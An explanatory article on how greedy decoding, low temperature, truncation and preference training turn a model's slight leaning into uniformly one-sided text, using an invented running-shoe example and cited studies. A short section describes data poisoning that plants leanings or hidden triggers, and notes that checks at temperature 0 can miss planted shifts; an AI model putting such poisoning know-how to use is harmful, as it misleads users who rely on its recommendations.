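# How low-temperature decoding and preference training turn a slight model leaning into one-sided text

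## How a model's leaning turns into text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text and then picking one. These steps are separate, and a mild preference in the probabilities can produce text that always favors the same option. Suppose a publisher uses a model to write a thousand articles recommending a running shoe, and the model gives brand A a probability of 60 percent and brand B 40 percent. If the model always picks the more probable brand, all thousand articles will recommend A.

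Luck cannot explain this, so something between the 60 percent leaning and the finished articles raised the share. If each article independently had a 60 percent chance of naming A, about 600 would do so, and the count would fall between 570 and 630 in about 95 percent of such batches. The chance of all thousand naming A would be 0.6^1000, or about 1 in 10^222.

Decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into text, could alone have made the articles one-sided. If the publisher's software always takes the most probable option, a 60 percent probability is enough for brand A to be chosen every time. Preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that human or machine raters prefer, could also have done it. It may have raised an original 60 percent to 99 before the publisher ever used the model. Retraining works more slowly. The articles go online, and a later model learns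 from text that mentions few alternatives to A. These effects can combine, and they need different fixes. A publisher can change a decoding setting in a minute, but that does little about a preference already trained into the model, or about a web full of articles on brand A.

The shoe example is invented, but real models do produce one-sided output like this. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) presented three commercial models with ten skincare products that had identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from fictional ones. The models recommended the real brand every time. Chu and Hou counted recommendations but didn't measure the probabilities behind them, so the models may have leaned heavily toward the real brand from the start.

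### Tokens, logits and the draw

Language models work with tokens, which Barolo (2026) describes in *From Tokens to Agents* as chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every one. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", "participants" might get 8 percent, "women" 6, "men" 5 and "students" 3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an article of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds.

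The probabilities begin as raw scores. For each token the network computes a number, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains the logit as a measure of fit between two lists of numbers, one that summarises the text so far and one that represents the candidate token. A formula known as softmax then converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that every probability is positive and the total is one. For two options with logits z_A and z_B, the sum cancels out of the ratio:

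P(A) / P(B) = e^(z_A − z_B)

The left-hand side is the odds of A against B. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, is the gap between the two logits. When A is favored over B by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.405. Logits of 2.405 and 2 produce that leaning, as do 10.405 and 10.

The network outputs a whole set of probabilities, and selecting one token from the set is a separate decision. Aboulalaâ therefore objects to the common description of this process as "predicting the best next word." The most literal way to select is to draw a token at random, with each token's chance of being drawn equal to its probability. Over the long run, a token with a probability of 60 percent is drawn 60 times in 100.

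Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option. Random draws would keep the shoe articles near 60 to 40, but greedy decoding would choose A for every article, as long as A stayed ahead under each prompt. It would do the same at 51 to 49, because it uses only the ranking. A setting called temperature (T) allows results between these two by raising every probability to the power 1/T before the draw.

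Most tokens in a shopping article don't determine which brand it recommends. The model picks the brand at one point, the fork, perhaps just after "For most runners we recommend", and that choice can determine the subject of the whole article. If it picks brand A, it calculates each later probability with A's name already in the text, and the following sentences describe A's cushioning and price.

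### From base model to assistant

A model gets its first probabilities from text alone. In pretraining, developers run it over trillions of tokens, have it predict each next token, and adjust it to reduce its error. The measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. This choice has a consequence for leanings. Suppose a share q of the texts that reach a certain fork go on to name A and the rest name B, and the model gives A the probability p. Its average error is

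−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p equals q. With q at 0.6, a model that answers 0.6 has an average error of 0.67, and a model that answers 0.99 has one of 1.85. Pretraining punishes one-sidedness. It pulls the model towards the proportions in its data, though a real model only approximates them.

The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. Barolo notes that an early assistant, InstructGPT, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by human annotators, while newer systems often use millions of examples, some machine-generated.

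Preference training usually follows. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Annotators compare several responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like a response, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In lecture slides, Lambert adds a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves the model on questions whose answers someone can check. Developers can leave stages out, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*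 (2026) examines some models that went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn and others that went straight to reinforcement learning.

Unlike pretraining, preference training does not push a model to produce each kind of text in proportion to how often it appears in the data. When a rater compares an article on A with an article on B, the result records only which one the rater liked, not how often each should appear. Aboulalaâ observes that optimizing for a reward concentrates probability on the preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy, so an assistant's probabilities are a poorer guide to frequencies than its base model's.

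### Shares of probability and right answers

A leaning is one option's share of the probability that a model gives to all the competing options on a question with no single right answer. If brand A's name has a 30 percent chance of being the next word, brand B's has 20 percent, and the remaining half goes to words that name no brand, the leaning is 60 to 40 toward A. Strictly, A's share should include every wording that ends up recommending A, even the roundabout ones. A 60 percent leaning toward A is not a judgement that A makes the better shoe. Aboulalaâ warns against reading a token probability of 0.7 as a degree of belief, since it is an estimate of how often that token follows that context.

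When a question has a right answer, there is a good case for taking the model's top option. If a model gives 60 percent to the correct result of a sum and 40 percent to a wrong one, random sampling gets the sum wrong four times in ten, while greedy decoding gets it right every time. Greedy decoding always gets the sum wrong when the wrong result is on top, but a model that usually ranks the correct result first will gain accuracy overall. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) accepts a loss of variety for this reason, arguing that correctness matters more than diversity in mathematics and programming.

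A request for a running shoe has no single correct answer. The 40 percent for B reflects, at least in part, texts whose writers recommended B, so it should not be treated as an error rate to reduce. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a continuation that is correct in 45 percent of contexts. Writing it 45 percent of the time is right, and always writing it over-represents it. The distortion is hard to notice in a single article, because an article that recommends A may be sensible. It is visible only across the whole collection, in which no article recommends B.

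Keeping the proportions does not correct any bias in them. If A reached 60 percent because its maker paid for most of the reviews, a faithful random draw will reproduce the effect of the payments. A question with no right answer can also gain one when the person asking adds details. If the shoe must fit a wide foot and only A comes in a wide fit, favouring A is no longer a distortion.

### Where leanings come from

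A model's leaning usually comes from the mix of text in its pretraining data. According to Barolo, patterns that are common in the data become common in the output. Much of that data comes from the web. In Dolma, an openly published training set of three trillion tokens, 85.3 percent came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. A brand that many pages praise starts with an advantage, but high sales don't guarantee that a model will recommend a brand. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models frequently left out large, established brands when the prompt named only a product category. Adding details about the buyer's needs could bring omitted brands back, so a leaning depends on both the model and the prompt.

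Much smaller sets of text can also matter if they are added during post-training. Language models often write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this cliché to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

Annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Measuring raters' preferences more accurately would not remove this bias, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would still favor the conventional answer. Barolo adds that raters' political and moral assumptions pass into the model in the same way.

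An automated reward can favor wording that nobody intended it to favor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in many of their metaphors. OpenAI had trained an optional personality, "Nerdy", with a reward for playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, that reward scored responses with the creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI also found many examples with the words in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training text and strengthen the habit. The case therefore involves both preference training and retraining on model outputs, but OpenAI did not separate their contributions to the habit's growth.

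Finally, someone can plant a leaning on purpose by placing text where a developer is likely to collect it, which is a form of data poisoning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes attackers who craft training samples with a specific aim, sometimes so that the unwanted output appears only after a hidden trigger.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

The mode of a distribution is its single most probable option, and mode collapse is a loss of variety within one model, whose outputs concentrate on a few options. Writers sometimes confuse it with model collapse, but mode collapse can happen without a model training on another model's text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes the typical case, in which post-trained models produce more uniform summaries, reasoning and open-ended writing than their base versions. Mode collapse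 is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines it as outputs that resemble one another more than the target texts do, and points out that some models vary too much on some datasets.

Model collapse is a decline over several generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Xie and Hu describe how common patterns grow more common with every generation while rare ones fade, because each new model starts from data that has already lost some of its rare cases. *Context Collapse* (2026) separates an early phase, in which rare cases disappear, from a late phase, in which the output no longer reflects the diversity of the original data and often shrinks to a narrow range.

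From the outside, that late phase can look like mode collapse. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* adds to the confusion by applying the term "mode collapse" to a model that narrowed while training repeatedly on its own solutions. The reliable way to tell mode collapse from model collapse is by cause. If preference training had moved the shoe model to 99 percent for A, that would be mode collapse. If a later model gave B almost no probability because it had trained on the thousand articles, and its successors went further the same way, that would be model collapse. If the publisher had only used greedy decoding, neither would have occurred, since the model would still give B a 40 percent probability.

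## What temperature and truncation do to a 60 percent leaning

Greedy decoding turns a 60 percent leaning into a 100 percent one, but the big commercial chat systems don't normally decode greedily. They draw tokens at random after reshaping the probabilities, either with a temperature or with a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. The effect of these settings on a leaning is simple to calculate, and it is fairly small at the values people commonly choose.

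### The rule for two options

In practice the software applies a temperature T by dividing every logit by T before the softmax, which amounts to raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. The rescaling multiplies A and B by the same factor, which cancels out of their odds:

odds of A at temperature T = (P(A) / P(B))^(1/T)

log-odds of A at temperature T = (z_A − z_B) / T

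Temperature T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T, called the sharpening exponent. A 60/40 leaning toward A has odds of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds become 1.5² = 2.25 and A's share rises to 2.25/3.25, or 69 percent. Temperatures above 1 weaken the leaning, and at a temperature of 2 A's share falls to 55 percent.

The table shows the percentage of the time the favorite comes up, from four starting probabilities. In the last column, the favorite is a brand at 20 percent, and sixteen other brands have 5 percent each.

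| Temperature | 51 against 49 | 60 against 40 | 90 against 10 | 20 against sixteen 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 64 | 96 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 69 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 53 | 79 | 99.9 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 88 | over 99.9 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 98 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The temperature that produces a given share equals the original log-odds divided by the log-odds of that share. A 95 percent share has log-odds of 2.944, so a 60/40 leaning reaches it at a temperature of 0.405/2.944, or about 0.14. A 90/10 leaning reaches it at 0.75, and a 51/49 leaning only at 0.014. A common setting such as 0.7 therefore raises a 90/10 leaning to about 96 percent but a 60/40 leaning to only about 64 percent.

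An ordinary temperature therefore cannot fully explain the thousand shoe articles. If each article makes one independent choice at temperature 0.7, about 640 of them will recommend A, and the chance that all thousand do is about 1 in 10^193. Even at 0.1, about 17 articles would recommend B.

### Several brands at once

With more than two options, each one's share is its probability raised to the power 1/T, divided by the sum of all the probabilities raised to that power. The odds between any two brands still follow the two-option rule. In the table's last column, the favorite starts with odds of 4 to 1 against each of its sixteen rivals. At a temperature of 0.5 those odds become 16 to 1, so the favorite is now as probable as all its rivals together, and its share has risen from 20 percent to 50. A favorite with a small share can therefore gain a lot from a low temperature if many rivals split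 the rest.

If a single rival holds the other 80 percent, the same 20 percent share shrinks to 6 percent at a temperature of 0.5. The effect of temperature on a brand's share therefore depends on both the size of that share and how the rest is divided.

Lowering the temperature can at first make the second most likely option more likely too. Suppose that at temperature 1, brand A has 40 percent, B has 30 and six small brands have 5 each. At 0.5, A rises to 60 percent and B to 34, both at the expense of the small brands. At 0.2, A has 81 percent and B has fallen to 19, and at 0, B is never chosen. In general, a slight reduction from 1 raises an option's probability exactly when the logarithm of that probability is above the probability-weighted average of the logarithms for all options.

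### The threshold effect

Greedy decoding changes its output only when a different option becomes the most likely. Suppose A and B are the only brands, and new training text raises A's probability from 45 to 55 percent. Random draws at a temperature of 1 will then name A ten percentage points more often. At a temperature of 0.7, A's share rises from 43 to 57 percent, and at 0.2 it rises from 27 to 73 percent. Under greedy decoding, it rises from 0 to 100 percent. Near an even split, a temperature of T multiplies a small change in probability by about 1/T.

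Larger changes can have no effect under greedy decoding. If a brand's probability rises from 10 percent to 30 percent while a rival's stays at 40, sampling at a temperature of 1 names the brand three times as often, but greedy decoding still never names it. At a temperature of 0.2, with the remaining probability split among brands at 5 percent each, its share of draws would rise from about 0.1 percent to about 19 percent.

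Someone trying to plant a leaning therefore gets very uneven results. If planted text raises a brand from 10 percent to 30 but another brand still leads, users who decode greedily see no change. Once a few more points carry the brand past the leader, they see it every time. A check at temperature 0 can therefore miss a leaning that has tripled, or show a complete reversal when the probabilities have hardly moved.

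### Why people lower the temperature

One of the original reasons for low temperatures was to avoid tokens that make no sense in the context. At every step, tens of thousands of these tokens still get some probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) called them the "unreliable tail". Each is very unlikely, but together they have more probability than they should. Aboulalaâ puts their typical total at a few percent. If it is 3 percent at every step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model then writes everything that follows with the mistake in its context.

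Holtzman and colleagues tested decoding rules on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, by having it continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities produced incoherent text. One passage about stranded whales contained the invented word "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. With greedy decoding, 73.66 percent of passages ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28 percent of passages by human writers.

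A moderately low temperature suppresses the tail with little effect on close choices. Suppose that A has 58.2 percent and B 38.8, which is still a 60/40 leaning, and that 30,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 3 percent equally. At a temperature of 0.7, the nonsense tokens' total falls to about 0.01 percent, while A's lead over B grows only to 64/36, because the exponent changes odds of half a million to one far more than odds of 1.5 to one. That makes 0.7 a reasonable compromise for a user who wants coherent text without much distortion, but it can also make loops more common. Holtzman and colleagues found that 0.78 percent of passages ended in loops when they drew only from the 40 most probable tokens, and 8.86 percent did when they also used a temperature of 0.7.

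People also lower the temperature to get the same answer each time. Mistral AI's documentation page *Temperature* recommends zero for software that sorts articles into categories, and very low values for mathematics and healthcare. It also shows the drawback on a question with no right answer. Asked to name the best mythical creature in one word, the company's 7B model always answers "Dragon" at zero. At 0.2, other answers such as "Unicorn" become possible.

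The accuracy argument for low temperatures may be weaker than this advice suggests. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three small or mid-sized open models 240 arithmetic problems under greedy decoding and at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Accuracy hardly changed for the two instruction-trained models. One scored 30.4 percent with greedy decoding and 30.3 percent at a temperature of 1, and the other scored 11.7 and 12.1, so greedy decoding reduced variety with almost no gain in accuracy. Only the base model got worse, from 5.8 percent to 3.8. All three did badly, so the result may not carry over to models that get most problems right.

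### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation deals with the tail more directly, by deleting the unlikely tokens. The software then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws from those tokens. The three common rules differ in where they set the cutoff.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Setting k to 1 gives greedy decoding, and any higher value leaves a 60/40 split between two tokens unchanged. Its weakness is that k is fixed. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", where nearly all the probability belongs to one token, with "The story begins with", where many tokens are reasonable. Using the same k for both will include nonsense tokens after the first phrase and exclude good ones after the second.

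Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, to address this. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when probability is concentrated on a few tokens and grows when it is spread out. At a top-p of 0.9, A's 60 percent falls short of the threshold, so B stays in the set and the split remains 60/40. Once top-p is lowered to 0.6, A meets the threshold alone, B is dropped, and A's share jumps from 60 percent to 100.

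Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. B has two thirds of A's probability, so it is kept at any min-p setting up to about 0.67.

The next table applies these rules at a temperature of 1 and gives the favorite's resulting share in percent.

| Rule | 60 against 40 | 20 against sixteen 5s |
|---|---|---|
| top-k of 40 | 60 | 20 |
| top-k of 5 | 60 | 50 |
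| top-p of 0.9 | 60 | 22 |
| top-p of 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
| min-p of 0.1 | 60 | 20 |
| min-p of 0.3 | 60 | 100 |

Mild truncation barely changes either leaning. But when there are many rivals, a tight setting can raise the favorite's probability considerably, because it removes brands that each had little probability but together had most of it. In the example, every rival has a quarter of the favorite's probability, so a min-p setting just above 0.25 removes all sixteen at once.

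Top-p can also exclude a brand because of tokens that name no brand. Suppose the next token is "the" with 50 percent probability, A with 30 percent and B with 20 percent. The leaning between the brands is still 60/40. But at a top-p of 0.8, B is excluded because "the" and A already add up to 80 percent. Temperature doesn't have this effect, because at any given temperature the odds between A and B depend only on their own logits.

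One program may sometimes produce B while another with the same settings never does, because they apply temperature and truncation in different orders. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. In that order, a temperature of 0.1 turns 60/40 into 98/2, and a top-p of 0.95 then removes B. Google's documentation for its Gemini models puts temperature last, after top-k and top-p. B then passes the top-p step with its original 40 percent, and temperature reduces it to about 2 percent of draws.

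### Defaults, and models that no longer accept a temperature

The defaults in major APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to call a model, have little effect on a single choice. The same Google documentation lists a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95, which leave a 60/40 choice between two tokens unchanged. In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google strongly recommends keeping the Gemini 3 models at their default temperature of 1.0. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning. Mistral AI gives the opposite advice for mathematics, so the best setting evidently depends on the model.

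Defaults in open-source libraries have varied more. Through 2025, the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library decoded greedily unless the user or the model's configuration file turned sampling on. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 by default. With nothing else changed, the shoe publisher would get A every time with the first default and about 62 percent of the time with the second.

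Several recent commercial models have taken the choice away from users:

- **OpenAI.** An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, rejects a temperature of 0.2 and gives 1 as the only supported value. According to Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only when the user sets reasoning effort to "none".
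- **Anthropic.** The company restricted the settings in steps. Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to a notice that TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that a restriction on these settings in Claude Opus 5 carries over to the two newer models. Some older models remain adjustable: Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still refer in November to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.
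- **Google.** Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API on July 21, 2026. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) add that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values.

Users can easily miss that a model is ignoring a setting, because the request still succeeds. The open-source home automation assistant home-generative-agent found that it had been sending its own default temperature of 0.2 to Gemini models without showing this in its logs. The project concluded that every standard Gemini installation had been running with worse settings than Google recommends. But Google says that the project's default model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignores the value. If so, a user who assumed the 0.2 was applied would have expected it to turn a 60/40 leaning into 88/12, but it had no effect.

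These restrictions weaken decoding as an explanation for one-sided text from the newest commercial models. If a model accepts only a temperature of 1 and still names A in all thousand articles, the publisher's settings didn't cause it. The model's own probabilities probably favored A heavily by the point where it had to choose, perhaps because of preference training. But a fixed temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and outsiders can't always see what value a company uses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still choose any temperature.

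### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Because computers round numbers, greedy decoding may not give the same text every time for the same prompt, as it would in theory. The result of adding several rounded numbers can depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A model's logits come from very long sums. Servers usually process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the hardware divides up those sums, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits on a busy server and on a quiet one.

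Grover also suggests that outputs could be less consistent in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference might send a token to a different subnetwork. Grover did not measure this under greedy decoding, and ran each problem only once on the assumption that the output would not vary.

Rounding matters only when the top two options are almost equally likely. Many systems calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If A has a logit of 10.405 and B has 10, a 60/40 leaning, the gap is more than six of those steps, and small rounding differences won't reverse it. A 51/49 leaning is a gap of only 0.04, less than one step, so rounding could erase it or put B on top.

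So the variation at temperature 0 does not restore the model's proportions. A 60/40 leaning still produces A 100 percent of the time, and a 51/49 leaning can split in a ratio that depends on the hardware and the server's workload, not on the model's probabilities. An article also contains many near-ties unrelated to the brand, such as whether to write "comfortable" or "cushioned", and if one of them flips, the rest of the text can change. A publisher who runs the same prompt twice may therefore get two differently worded articles that both recommend A.

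## From one choice to whole texts and many prompts

The two-option rule describes a single draw between two tokens. But an article takes hundreds of draws, a recommendation of A can begin in several ways, and a large collection of articles usually comes from many prompts. Depending on these details, greedy decoding can turn a 60 percent leaning toward A into a collection where 100, 60 or 0 percent of the articles recommend A.

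### One early choice

Temperature acts on every token, but its effect on the choice of brand usually doesn't build up over the length of an article. Once the article has named A at the fork, the next brand name is almost certain to be A as well, and lowering the temperature barely changes a probability of 99.9 percent. The share of articles that recommend A therefore depends on the odds at the fork.

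Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such points in the output of GPT-3.5. They had the model write an answer greedily, then went back to each token, swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5 percent, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. In one question about an American actress, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the point where the model named someone born on a certain date. There it wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation after that ended with the wrong actress, Mia Sara.

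Some forks occurred at seemingly trivial tokens. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common final answer depended on whether the model's next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by". Which brand a model names could likewise depend on a word that has nothing to do with brands.

Forks were harder to find in stories. Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opening sentence and two possible endings, and the odds between the endings changed abruptly along the greedy text in only 7 percent of stories, compared with 63 percent for a puzzle about the last letters of names. But this test covers only the tokens the model chose. When the researchers also counted the alternatives to those tokens, the model had on average a 27 percent chance of finishing a story without drawing a token that would have greatly changed those odds. Greedy decoding may have kept to the likelier ending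 at each fork.

Thirty continuations per alternative is a small sample, and chance variation can look like a fork. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 multiple-choice questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models. Most of the apparent jumps disappeared, and the shares of the different answers stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at a few points. For open-ended text, the clearest evidence comes from diffusion models, which don't write strictly from left to right. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that the first gendered word settled the protagonist's gender in at least 97 percent of these models' stories.

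A text can also contain several choices. Suppose an essay on a new tax makes five points, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of favoring the tax. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces an essay with all five points in favor only 8 percent of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 16 percent. Greedy decoding produces such an essay every time, so it removes the disagreement within each essay as well as the differences between essays.

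### Words before the fork

Sharpening also changes the words before the choice of brand, and those words can make one brand more likely. Suppose the model opens 60 percent of its shoe articles with a paragraph on price and recommends brand A in 45 percent of those. It opens the other 40 percent with comfort and recommends A in 82.5 percent of those. Overall, it recommends A in 27 + 33 = 60 percent of the articles.

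Greedy decoding always opens with price, where B leads by 55 to 45, so every article recommends B even though the model leans toward A overall. Sampling approaches this result gradually as the temperature drops. A's share is still 60 percent at a temperature of 0.7, then falls to 57 percent at 0.5 and 35 percent at 0.2. It falls slowly at first because the model writes fewer comfort articles but a larger share of them recommend A, and these two effects nearly cancel out.

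### Many prompts, many leanings

An opening paragraph affects the choice of brand much as a change to the prompt would. A publisher who uses one prompt a thousand times has one leaning, while a company whose customers ask for shoes in their own words has thousands, one for each wording. A 60 percent leaning may be only the average of these.

If each prompt offers a single choice between A and B, A's share under greedy decoding is the fraction of prompts on which A leads. The table shows A's share in percent for four sets of prompts, each with an average leaning of 60 percent.

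| A's leaning on each prompt | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on every prompt | 60 | 69 | 100 |
| Spread evenly from 30 to 90 | 60 | 64 | 67 |
| 100 on six prompts in ten, 0 on the rest | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 96 on four prompts in ten, 36 on the rest | 60 | 54 | 40 |

In the second row, A leads wherever its leaning is above 50 percent, which covers 40 of the 60 points in the range, or two thirds of the prompts. In the third row, sharpening has no effect, because a probability of 0 or 100 percent stays the same at any temperature. In the last row, A is far ahead on a minority of prompts, which raises its average, but B is narrowly ahead on the rest, so sharpening lowers A's average.

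Real prompts vary in this way. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, gave GPT-2 twenty sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract". The contract can be the thing understood or begin a new clause, as in "the contract would be changed". Across 100 completions per opening, GPT-2 began a new clause 27 percent of the time on average, but some openings favored it. At a temperature of 0.6, the average fell only to 23 percent. If every opening had leaned 27 to 73, the two-option rule would have predicted 16 percent. When they searched for a single highly probable completion of each opening, a quarter of these completions still began a new clause.

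Che and colleagues report a similarly small change in stories by Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model that they used for comparison. They took 60 occupations and put each into three templates, two asking for a short story and one for a brief fictional biography, all of about 80 words. That made 180 prompts, with 20 stories per prompt at each setting. A larger model labeled each protagonist's gender, and its labels agreed with human judgments in 98.5 percent of a sample of 200 diffusion-model stories. These were Qwen's results:

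| Decoding | Stories with a female protagonist (percent) |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 78.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 79.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 with a top-p of 0.9 | 80.5 |
| Greedy | 81.7 |

If Qwen had given women a 78.6 percent probability on every prompt, a temperature of 0.5 would have produced about 93 percent women, and greedy decoding 100 percent. The share of women actually rose by only 3.1 percentage points in total. Qwen's leanings probably differed between prompts, favoring women on about four fifths of them and men on most of the rest. Many of the probabilities may also have been close to 0 or 100 percent already, which would leave little for decoding to amplify.

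Decoding can change the results for individual occupations even when the overall share stays stable. Greedy decoding makes every prompt all-or-nothing, and the changes can cancel out in the total. For example, if one prompt leaned 70 percent toward women and another 30 percent, greedy decoding would move them to 100 and 0 percent, and their average would stay at 50. A reader of many stories about one occupation could therefore see a much more one-sided result than they would expect from the 3.1 points.

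### When wordings split the favorite's share

Greedy decoding can also reverse a leaning on a single prompt, because it picks the most probable token without adding up the probabilities of tokens that lead to the same answer. Suppose three possible first words each have a 20 percent probability and lead to a recommendation of A, while a fourth has a 40 percent probability and leads to B. A is ahead by 60 to 40, but greedy decoding recommends B because B has the most probable first word.

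At a temperature of 1, split wording does no harm, since each of A's wordings adds to its total. Below 1, it works against the option with more wordings. If n equally likely first words lead to A and only one leads to B, then

odds of A at temperature T = n^(1 − 1/T) × (P(A) / P(B))^(1/T)

With three wordings, A's share falls from 60 percent at a temperature of 1 to 53 percent at 0.7 and 43 percent at 0.5. At about 0.63, a setting people might use, the two brands are level, and the 60 percent leaning disappears without any change in the model.

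*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem in multiple-choice testing, where different strings for the same idea compete for a limited amount of probability. Asked what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub". If the listed options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" but not "bathtub", that probability goes to neither option, and "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" if the first option reads "U.S. of A."

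Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". On one set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. But the correction favors any rare phrase, so split wording may not account for the whole gain. On a sentence-completion test, the correction lowered the model's accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 percent.

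A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that the competition cannot change the winner when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed ones. In the shoe example, the gap between one of A's wordings and B's is 20 points, but A's other two wordings hold 40, so a reversal is possible. If A's main wording had 52 percent, its other wordings 8 and B 40, the gap would be 12 points and the competition could not change the winner.

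This may affect brands less than opinions. "Our top pick is" and "We recommend" can each come before either brand's name, so competition between the two phrases needn't hurt A, provided both lead to A equally often. A brand's name also tends to begin with the same token wherever it appears. A favorable view of a tax, however, can start with "Yes", "Broadly" or "I support", and each of these openings may already partly determine which view the text expresses.

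### Sharpening whole texts

Greedy decoding's choice also depends on where the wordings split. Suppose the model names the brand first, with 60 percent for A and 40 for B. It then has three equally likely ways to finish a recommendation of A, but only one for B. The complete texts have the same probabilities as before, three at 20 percent and one at 40. This time greedy decoding writes A, because the model chooses the brand before A's 60 percent is divided among the three wordings.

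Ordinary temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, using only the text so far. An alternative, known as power sampling, raises the probability of each complete text to a power and then rescales the results to add up to one. With an exponent of 2, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, the two methods favor different brands:

- **Token by token:** A's weight is 0.6² = 0.36 and B's is 0.4² = 0.16, so A gets 69 percent. The choice among A's three endings comes later and doesn't affect this share.
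- **Whole texts:** A's weight is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and B's is 0.4² = 0.16, so B gets 57 percent.

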